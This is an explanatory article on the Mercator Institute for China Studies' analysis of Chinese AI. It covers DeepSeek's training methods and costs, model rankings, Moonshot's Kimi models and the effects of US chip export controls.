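# MERICS on Chinese Large Language Models, DeepSeek and AI Competitiveness

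## MERICS and how it describes China's AI industry

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a think tank in Berlin that studies contemporary China and its relations with Europe. Since 2023 its analysts have regularly published reports and short comments on Chinese artificial intelligence. They write about language models from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek, the chips those models run on, and what European governments and firms should do in response. Much of this work is about how far China can get in AI without foreign technology. That question became pressing in October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them.

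Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in November 2013 and is still its only shareholder. By the tenth anniversary, the foundation had given EUR 33 million and promised another 12 million over five years, according to MERICS's *Getting China right* (2023). The institute then had more than 40 employees. Governments now also pay for a good part of the work. The foundation supplied 52.6 percent of the 2024 budget of just under EUR 4 million, according to MERICS's *Governance*. For 2025, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the institute's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists up to EUR 470,000 from the German Foreign Office and up to 170,000 from the research ministry. Britain's Foreign Office contributed up to 160,000, some of it for a project described only as "internal, confidential".

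MERICS claims sole editorial control and refuses money that gives funders a say over findings. Still, the officials who read its work often help pay for it, and its choice of questions reflects that. Its relations with Beijing are bad. In March 2021 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced sanctions on ten European individuals and four institutions, including MERICS (2021), and MERICS researchers have had limited access to China since then.

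Most of MERICS's AI analysis comes from one project, the China Tech Observatory, which began on 26 September 2024. The German research ministry is paying about EUR 460,000 for it over three years (MERICS, 2024). That is roughly EUR 150,000 a year for a team of five covering six fields, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. This may help explain why so many of the texts are short. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, called China a "competitor and systemic rival in science and research" and wanted the project to help Germany judge the risks of cooperation.

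Three people write nearly all MERICS's AI material. Antonia Hmaidi, who leads the Observatory, works mainly on semiconductors. Rebecca Arcesati covers AI policy and regulation. Wendy Chang follows the companies and their models. She has a master's degree in computer science from MIT and built text-analysis systems as a software engineer before joining MERICS (MERICS, *Wendy Chang*).

### How the analysts work

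Two longer texts set out the general picture. Arcesati's policy brief for MERICS, *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, appeared in April 2024. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, followed in July 2025 and is a 40-minute read with 90 endnotes. MERICS also publishes comments, which run to a few hundred words and usually cover a single event. They judge events that are still unfolding, so they can become outdated. *Industrial Policy and Technology*, a dated list of MERICS publications, shows the comments appearing in batches every few months, alongside podcasts and articles for other outlets.

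The 2025 report draws mostly on published sources, citing Chinese policy documents, Chinese technology media, company announcements, the Western press and studies by other institutes, such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chang and colleagues judge the quality of language models by two public rankings rather than by tests of their own. In Chatbot Arena, volunteers vote blind between the answers of two chatbots, and SuperCLUE scores models on tasks in Chinese.

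MERICS analysts sometimes collect their own data on money, authorship and software use. Arcesati's brief, for example, draws on earlier MERICS research which found that Europe-based investors took part in 3.7 percent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2017 and 2022. But the analysts never measure how well a model or a chip performs, and rely on other people's measurements for that. They are strongest on what Beijing wants and what it pays for, because they can go to the original documents.

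Even the documents are getting harder to use. In March 2025, Hmaidi wrote in MERICS's *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China’s progress harder to decipher* that China's science ministry had renamed its departments so that their titles no longer showed what each one did, with the "Department of Basic Research" becoming "Department I".

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Foundation model is a broader term for any large general-purpose model on which developers build more specific applications. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, while inference means running the trained model to answer users. Developers measure and price that use in tokens, small units of text often shorter than a word. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to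 download and run, but usually withholds the training data and training code. Outsiders can therefore build on the model but cannot recreate it. Chang and colleagues note that outsiders also cannot check the training data for bias.

### Three layers

The July 2025 report divides AI technology into a "stack" of three layers: chips at the bottom, machine-learning frameworks (the software toolkits developers use to build models) in the middle, and models and their applications at the top. The report uses the stack to assess China's progress toward an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem across hardware and software, a goal Xi Jinping set out at a Politburo session in April 2025. It finds that progress differs greatly between layers.

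China is weakest in chips, where Huawei and SMIC lead the domestic industry. SMIC is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs, and in mid-2025 it was the only Chinese firm able to produce advanced 7-nanometre chips. Cambricon, Moore Threads and others also design AI chips, but they compete for SMIC's limited output, and Huawei has access to up to 70 percent of it, according to Hmaidi's earlier work. Chinese chipmaking uses foreign technology at almost every step. Chang and colleagues list Western design software, foreign lithography machines and chemicals, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

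Customers in China also still bought American chips. According to the report, Nvidia sold more than 1 million of its H20 chips in China in 2024, compared with 200,000 AI chips for Huawei. The endnote cites a Reuters story from May 2024, which is too early for a full-year count, so these figures look more like a forecast than a record of sales. The gap is wide enough that Nvidia probably still outsold Huawei.

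This is also where the state spends most. In 2014 the government launched a fund, known as the Big Fund, to bring together scattered programmes for chip development and manufacturing. Its first phase, which ran until 2019, came to CNY 139 billion, and the second to CNY 204 billion. A third, of CNY 340 billion, followed in 2024. Planners meant the second phase to address weak points in China's supply chain, but both of the first two phases put large sums into front-end manufacturing, the stage at which a factory makes the chips themselves. Chang and colleagues call the results mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chipmaker, collapsed, while SMIC and the memory maker YMTC came to dominate their fields at home. Provinces and cities add their own money, and a Shenzhen state fund invests in many of the same companies as Huawei's investment arm.

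Government support for chips has grown since. In MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Chang wrote in December 2025 that the government was giving data centres energy subsidies to use domestic chips, which use more power for the same work. Beijing had long subsidised the supply of Chinese chips and was now also creating demand for them. Two months later, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati cited a Bloomberg report of up to CNY 500 billion (EUR 60 billion) in further subsidies, which would exceed any single phase of the Big Fund.

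China also depends on American technology in the middle layer, the software frameworks used to build models, but this dependence is less dangerous. Most developers worldwide use PyTorch or TensorFlow, which American companies created and released as open source. China has two main alternatives. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Chinese industry uses it fairly widely. Huawei released MindSpore as open source in 2020, with much less success. The evidence for this is the report's only count of its own, a search on 1 April 2025 of Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, which returned 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Search results are a crude measure of use, but Huawei develops MindSpore on Gitee, so the comparison should have favoured MindSpore. Huawei also joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and writes extensions that let the American frameworks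 run on its chips.

Chang and colleagues think it unlikely that the US could exploit this dependence by cutting China off, because both frameworks have such permissive licences. The report is somewhat inconsistent about the state's role in frameworks. One passage says state support is concentrated on frameworks and chips, while the key findings say Beijing entrusts frameworks to big technology companies. The second description fits the report's evidence better, since it names no fund or sum for frameworks comparable to the Big Fund.

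The report's chart, titled "Few players at the bottom, many on top", puts Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent in the upper layer, along with older software firms and several startups, including DeepSeek. China depends least on others in this layer, at least for the models themselves, but more for the chips they run on. Developers could borrow freely from open work abroad, especially Meta's LLaMA models, and the authorities kept the leading Western chatbots out of the home market.

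The state mostly helps model developers indirectly. The most tangible aid in the report is the compute voucher, with which local governments cover part of what a startup pays to buy or rent computing power for training, typically 20 to 50 percent. Shenzhen, the most generous, caps its vouchers at CNY 500 million a year across all companies. That is substantial for a startup, but only about one seven-hundredth of the Big Fund's third phase. Beyond the vouchers, Chang and colleagues argue that the government encourages the whole field instead of subsidising particular firms. It backs open-source software and has promoted AI in industry and services through the AI+ Initiative since 2024. The August 2025 action plan calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati reads such numbers as signals to officials and companies about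 where to focus their effort, rather than as binding targets.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the state more credit for the models. It concludes that government support played a "substantial role" in the success of China's open-weight models, though it was not the only cause. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as support. The state gave much less direct funding to models than to chips, but it did a lot for models if support includes promoting open source and shutting out foreign rivals. Direct funding is also growing. The 2025 report itself mentions an AI investment fund that China started in January 2025 with CNY 60 billion, and investors who privately worry that state capital will slow innovation.

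### From the "whole-of-nation" approach to private firms

Arcesati's April 2024 brief, published fifteen months earlier, gives the state a much more central role. It describes how Beijing was organising AI development under US pressure. Its main idea is the "whole-of-nation" approach, an old policy concept that Xi has revived. The government picks a technology it considers critical and brings the leading companies, laboratories and universities together to pool people, money and machines for a breakthrough.

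Her main example is Peng Cheng Lab, which the governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up in 2018. With Huawei, the lab was building the China Computing Net, a grid that links AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers and distributes their capacity. Gao Wen, the lab's director, compared it to electricity, in that users would pay for computing power without caring where it came from. The grid formed part of a larger national computing network, which China's main planning agency started in 2021. The grid was clearly useful under export controls because it could combine different kinds of chips and so get more out of a limited stock. The lab's machines had already helped Huawei to develop its PanGu language models.

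The authorities took the same approach to companies. In July 2023 they chose Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and three other firms to work on national standards for language models under the Shanghai AI Lab. Some in China wanted the state to go much further. Developers had produced 79 models by May 2023, and Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and delegate to China's political advisory conference, complained that this rush was spreading computing power too thin. He asked for state-led teams patterned on "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

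Arcesati saw an "inherent tension" between state steering and market-driven innovation by companies, and wrote that China might find the two hard to reconcile. She left open whether competing firms would share their computing power and help smaller rivals. She also warned that poor coordination could lead to fragmented and wasteful investment. By March 2023 more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres, and by the time her brief came out, the head of the new National Data Administration had urged local governments not to build blindly.

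By July 2025, after DeepSeek had appeared, MERICS's view had shifted since 2024 and leaned clearly towards crediting the market over the state. Chang and colleagues wrote that private companies which take off with little state support can often be the most disruptive. Their example was DeepSeek, though one company is weak evidence for a general rule about innovation. They also concluded that efforts to bend AI firms' choices to nationalist goals "rarely bear fruit". They still saw a useful role for the state, and praised the Hangzhou city government for the money and incentives it offers startups.

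The fear of waste also seemed to have come true. According to the report, hype among companies and local governments had left up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources unused. MERICS did not measure this itself; the figure is a journalist's upper bound, from a March 2025 article by Caiwei Chen in MIT Technology Review. Unused capacity can coexist with the chip shortage that the same report describes, because training a large model takes many good chips that work well together, and a half-empty data centre with weaker chips is a poor substitute.

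In December 2025 Chang took the push for domestic chips as proof of Beijing's "ability to make companies follow its policy". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier verdict that Beijing's steering efforts rarely bear fruit, unless one separates obedience from results. Officials can get a company to buy a Huawei chip, but that does not make the chip as good as Nvidia's. In January 2026 Beijing approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for some 400,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips. In MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, Chang called the decision a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions.

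## Chinese language models from Ernie to DeepSeek and Kimi

MERICS considers models the strongest layer of China's AI industry, but its view of how good they are has changed about once a year. In September 2024, Chang wrote in MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* that the industry had started late but was catching up. She blamed the delay on heavy regulation. Developers needed official approval before they could offer a chatbot to the public, and the first eight models, led by Ernie Bot from the search company Baidu, came out only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT.

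Regulation is only part of the explanation. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone for more than five months, and the rush of new Chinese models was already under way that spring. The rules seem to have delayed releases more than development.

By the time Chang wrote, the list of approved models had grown to 117. Alibaba had invested billions of dollars in at least five of the leading startups while developing its own open model, Qwen. Chang also noted that many Chinese models did well on global leaderboards, especially in Chinese-language tasks.

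Chang's main worry was access to foreign models. Many Chinese developers built on Meta's Llama models, and the US Commerce Department was considering restrictions on open models, though she thought these might be hard to carry out. OpenAI had already stopped Chinese developers from connecting their software to its models, and Chinese companies were offering those developers discounts to switch to their models.

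The worry about Llama quickly became outdated. Baichuan and 01.AI, two of the startups that relied on it, had used its architecture, which Meta had published and could not take back. Chinese developers also soon had strong open models of their own. Nathan Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of key open-weight models with ten entries between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine are from Chinese companies, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

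### How DeepSeek saved computing power

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is V3's base model with further training in reasoning, so it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. V3 was already close to the American models of a few months earlier, scoring 94.1 on the research firm SemiAnalysis's composite of four benchmarks (standard tests), compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it was R1 that frightened investors. Nvidia lost USD 589 billion in market value in one day, according to *DeepSeek + US China policy under Trump + Real estate*, MERICS's first assessment of the model.

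The savings in V3 came from several techniques, most of which other developers already knew in some form. The biggest is the "mixture of experts". Much of the model is divided into small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many. The method doesn't save memory, because all 671 billion parameters still have to be loaded.

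If the router sends most tokens to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, which could make the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router directly, making it less likely to pick busy experts and more likely to pick idle ones.

V3 also compresses its attention memory. While generating text, a language model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation they can take up much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter summary of those numbers and expands it when needed. This helps most at inference, where it lets one chip serve more users.

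The third saving came from low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the space and the chip can process them faster, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the sensitive steps. Its engineers also wrote their own software for moving data between chips, which mattered because Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to comply with US rules.

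R1's contribution was a cheap way to teach reasoning, which DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail. For each question in mathematics or programming, the model writes 16 answers. A simple program checks them, by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code on test cases, and rewards correct answers. The training algorithm then turns each reward into a score relative to the group:

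score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's method doesn't need the second model that the older standard method uses to estimate how good each answer should be.

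DeepSeek first tried this alone, without showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer during training, although nobody had programmed it to do this. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand readable examples at the start, a round of ordinary training on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

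### What the training cost

DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. On 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of USD 2 per chip-hour, the training would cost USD 5.6 million.

MERICS mistakenly attributed the chip count for DeepSeek's V3 model to R1. The January 2025 brief reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 with only about 2,000 H800 chips, and the MERICS report of July repeated this with the exact figure of 2,048. DeepSeek published R1's own figures only in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took another 80. Including the preparation of training data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or USD 294,000.

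The mix-up barely affects the total, since V3 accounts for about 95 percent of the combined chip-hours. But it obscures how little compute a reasoning step like R1's takes for anyone who already has a good base model. DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so every well-equipped laboratory in the world had such a model.

The published costs also leave a lot out. DeepSeek warned that V3's figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial runs. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that much of the public reaction missed this caveat. Salaries are missing too, and the rent is hypothetical. R1's figure likewise excludes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips. SemiAnalysis tried to work out a realistic total, and heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that the 5.6 million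 is probably only a small part of it. Estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

So USD 6 million is roughly the cost of repeating the two final runs if one already knew exactly what to do. MERICS's January brief described a model that beat Western competitors "at a fraction of the cost" but did not include this caveat. The July report did mention disputes about the true costs.

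DeepSeek may also have made an undisclosed saving by using other companies' work. OpenAI accused it of using OpenAI models' output without permission, which would have made R1 cheaper to train. DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though V3's training data came from the web and so contained some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not rule out copying, but he said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed to copy. This evidence makes the reinforcement learning results fairly secure but does not establish what V3 was trained on.

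### Rankings and what they measure

MERICS's July 2025 report describes how the models ranked in March. In Chatbot Arena's blind votes, R1 came sixth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max tenth, and GLM-4-Plus, from the Beijing company Zhipu, fourteenth. Chinese companies held five of the top 20 places. On the Chinese-language SuperCLUE benchmark, R1 came second to OpenAI's o3-mini. These results are more modest than those in MERICS's January brief, which said R1 outdid the best models on several benchmarks. Both can be true, because a model can win particular reasoning tests and still trail in general use.

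Arena votes are good evidence of what people like. The volunteers ask their own questions, and blind voting keeps them from favouring a brand. But a volunteer often can't tell whether the answer to a difficult question is correct, and may prefer the longer or better laid-out one. The votes are also weak evidence of how well a model does work that takes hours.

A rank also doesn't show how far apart the models are. Arena uses a rating system like the one in chess, and a model in sixth place could trail the leader by 20 points or by 100. Voters prefer the stronger model about 53 percent of the time when the gap is 20 points, which few users would notice, and about 64 percent of the time when it is 100.

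Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid some of these problems, but once the questions are public, developers can train for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. On this measure, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, before MERICS stated in July 2025 that China was "closing in on the US".

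### Cheap tokens

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 at a promotional price far below its American competitors' prices. Chang cited the release in MERICS's *China’s AI competition strategy* as an example of a general strategy. She argued that Chinese companies had stopped competing directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build the best model. Instead, they were trying to win users around the world with "decent, but not cutting-edge" models that were cheap to run and whose weights they gave away.

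Chang had good evidence that the models were spreading. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had exceeded downloads of American ones since late 2025, and the seven best open-weight models were all Chinese. Some Silicon Valley companies were using expensive American models for important decisions and Chinese ones for routine work. She expected price to matter more with agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, because they use far more tokens than chatbots.

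It is difficult to earn money from open-weight models. The developer pays a large cost once for training, while each answer costs only the chips and electricity needed to produce it. A company with a closed model can charge enough above that running cost to recover the cost of training. But any cloud company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, usually without paying the developer. These hosts compete with one another and with the developer, so the price falls towards the cost of running the model. As Chang wrote, the hosts take the profits on much of the overseas traffic. DeepSeek was especially exposed because, as a startup, it lacked the infrastructure to serve its models on a large scale.

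A popular model therefore doesn't necessarily bring in the money to develop the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer gets less of that feedback, and less money, when most of its users run its models on other companies' servers. Chang acknowledged that the strategy might not bring profits "right away", but did not say when it would.

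Her description of quality fitted V4 well. In the comments under *How far behind are open models?*, one reader placed V4-Pro, the larger version, either five months or eight to nine months behind closed models, depending on which ones are compared. Another had expected it to narrow the gap more. Lambert's timeline does not include V4.

### Kimi K3

Three months later the description no longer fitted the best Chinese model. On 16 July 2026 the startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model like V3 but with about four times as many parameters (2.8 trillion). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models, but beat all the others tested. These were the company's own results. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early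 benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work.

Later measurements by others mostly supported what Moonshot had said. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, were closed and the next four were open. In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on that index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

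*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such scores into time by counting the days open models took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index and averaging over the whole period since January 2026, estimates a lag of four months. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both rest largely on benchmarks, and the LessWrong analysis suggests that private tests would show a wider gap. Even so, a model that is three or four months behind and second on a major index is more than decent.

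Chang's description of cheap tokens also fits the top Chinese models less well than it did. The Decoder reported that K3 cost about USD 0.94 per task, roughly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro costs USD 2 per million input tokens and USD 10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Price per token can also mislead, because a model with half the price per token costs the same to use if it needs twice as many tokens for the same job.

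Chinese models are still often cheaper, and some, such as V4, are very cheap. But Moonshot seems to have concluded that it can charge American prices once its model is nearly as good. It also sells access before the hosts can. K3.1 Pro was available only from Moonshot on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November, so Moonshot was the only seller for almost two weeks.

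### The forecast turn to applications

Kimi also fits poorly with a forecast MERICS made in July 2025. Chang and colleagues thought DeepSeek's success had in a way ended the "battle of hundred models". They expected fewer companies to train their own models and more to build applications on the winners' models, because good models were now free, advanced chips were scarce and the government wanted practical uses. Their examples were 01.AI, which had announced that it would stop training new models and offer services based on DeepSeek; Baichuan, which had moved into medical AI; and Kimi, which was exploring more specific applications.

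Moonshot kept building models, although MERICS expected it to turn to applications instead. It released Kimi K2 in the same month as the MERICS report and has since built some of the largest open models in the world. It also developed applications, as MERICS predicted, and now sells a coding tool and an office assistant alongside its models.

The forecast was more accurate for the industry as a whole. Neither 01.AI nor Baichuan appears in Lambert's timeline, and most of its recent entries come from Zhipu and Moonshot. But the field has not shrunk to one or two winners. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists new models from MiniMax, Alibaba and Ant Group in a single week of February 2026.

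Baidu, which led the first group in 2023, has lost the most ground. Chang and colleagues did not mention Ernie when they described the leading models of March 2025, and Lambert's timeline also omits it. Baidu long kept Ernie closed. It released the weights of the Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open model could attract. But it launched the more powerful Ernie 5.0 that November as a closed model.

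Alibaba releases both closed and open-weight Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Max, which came tenth on Chatbot Arena, was closed, while the main Qwen3 models of April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 of February 2026 are open-weight. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Tunguz (2026) listed it among the open releases expected in the following weeks. Chang and colleagues observed in 2025 that many Chinese companies open their slightly older models and keep the best ones to sell. Baidu and Alibaba have both done this at times, whereas DeepSeek with R1 and Moonshot with K3.1 Pro released their best models openly.

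## Whether US export controls hold back Chinese AI

Four years after the first US restrictions on chip sales to China, the best Chinese models are only three to four months behind the best American ones. Some analysts conclude that the controls have failed, while MERICS has argued since January 2025 that they slow China down, though with a delay and many gaps. Washington has changed the rules so often that the argument depends heavily on which chips China could buy at the time.

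### The rules since 2022

The first rules, issued in October 2022, barred sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. US officials expected this to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The officials didn't know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Nvidia builds in electrical fuses so that it can switch off defective parts, and it blew some of them on its A100 chips to slow their connections while keeping their full processing power. It could legally sell the altered chip, the A800, to China. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, followed after a minor redesign.

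Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but banned both chips only in October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded USD 9 billion, although that figure includes chips that have little to do with AI.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the controls to most of the world. *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a MERICS comment by Hmaidi and Chang from February 2025, describes its three tiers. The US and 18 partners could buy advanced chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them at all. The remaining 120 or so countries received quotas, which they could raise by adopting equivalent controls. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third countries or renting them in foreign data centres.

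The framework also split the European Union, putting ten member states, including Germany and France, in the first tier and the other 17 in the second. A cloud company with customers in Austria would have had a reason to build its data centre in Germany, where it needed no permit. Hmaidi and Chang thought the quotas were high enough to make little difference at first, but they reported bad feeling in many European capitals.

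They expected Donald Trump to keep the framework because it suited his "America first" approach and he had left it in place while revoking other Biden orders. His administration repealed it three months later, in May 2025, and never issued a replacement. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the rule was not "worth replacing", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

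Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the controls, but in April 2025 the US administration required a licence to export it and said it would normally refuse one. Nvidia wrote off USD 5.5 billion. The administration reversed itself in July, but by then Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

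On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. By 11 May the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

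Few of the H200 chips reached China. In July, Kessler described "minimal exports". The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping, after selling USD 2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

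### Stockpiles and delay

Arcesati made MERICS's main argument within days of the stock market's fall in January 2025, writing in the MERICS brief that DeepSeek's breakthrough "is not a lesson on the failure of export controls". Chinese companies had been able to stockpile Nvidia chips before October 2023, and DeepSeek used chips of that kind. Chips last for years, so a ban on new purchases does little harm to a company with a full data centre until its next models need more computing power than the stockpile provides and competitors abroad have moved to better chips. R1 therefore appeared before the controls could have their full effect. According to the brief, the newer rules, including the Diffusion Framework, would hurt later still, "assuming that they are enforced".

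The first part of this is well supported. CSIS adds that while the A800 and H800 were legal, they were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. But the argument doesn't include a date by which the delay should end, so it can be used to explain away any good Chinese model. More than three years have passed since the October 2023 ban. In the LessWrong analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, as expected if the effect was delayed, but Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro later came close to the top again.

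The US, however, never applied the controls as strictly as Arcesati had assumed. Chinese companies bought H20s legally until April 2025, and the US dropped the Diffusion Framework before it could have an effect. The Commerce Department added no Chinese companies to its main export control list between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest such pause in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly rented Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia. MERICS's July 2025 report had described stockpiles, remote access and smuggling, and concluded that export controls "are not perfect firewalls". Because the controls were leaky, the record since 2023 is little evidence of what strict ones would have done.

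The January brief also said the controls might be forcing China's "traditionally wasteful" innovation system to become more efficient. This is compatible with Arcesati's view, because scarcity can make engineers more careful and still leave them with a worse model than they would have built with more chips. DeepSeek's software for moving data between H800s, for example, was a real innovation, but part of its value came from recovering speed that Nvidia had removed.

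### Where chips still limit Chinese companies

The July 2025 report found shortages at several points in the supply of Chinese AI chips, starting with manufacturing. SMIC's best process was the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. A smaller number generally means that more transistors fit into the same area. When Huawei moved production of its Ascend 910 chip from Taiwan's TSMC to SMIC, the new version, the 910B, had fewer cores on a larger piece of silicon. Its successor, the 910C, is two 910Bs in one package.

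Even those chips may not all be Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published *China's AI Chip Deficit* by its researcher Chris McGuire in December 2025. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, so outsiders can't tell how many of the finished chips came from SMIC.

High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. China could not make it in mid-2025, and Huawei was reportedly using a stockpile from South Korea. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million pieces of Ascend silicon in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. That much silicon would have been enough for 750,000 chips, at two pieces per chip.

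Software problems make the available Chinese chips less useful. Most developers write their models for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, still crashed often. A model that ran on one Ascend chip could also need substantial changes to run on the next. DeepSeek judged the Ascend 910C inadequate for training. The situation has improved at least for inference, as DeepSeek optimised its V4 model of April 2026 to run on Ascend chips.

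Nvidia appears to have outsold Huawei in 2024, which is consistent with this. Customers preferred Nvidia's chips, but Huawei also could not have supplied many more of its own even if demand had been higher.

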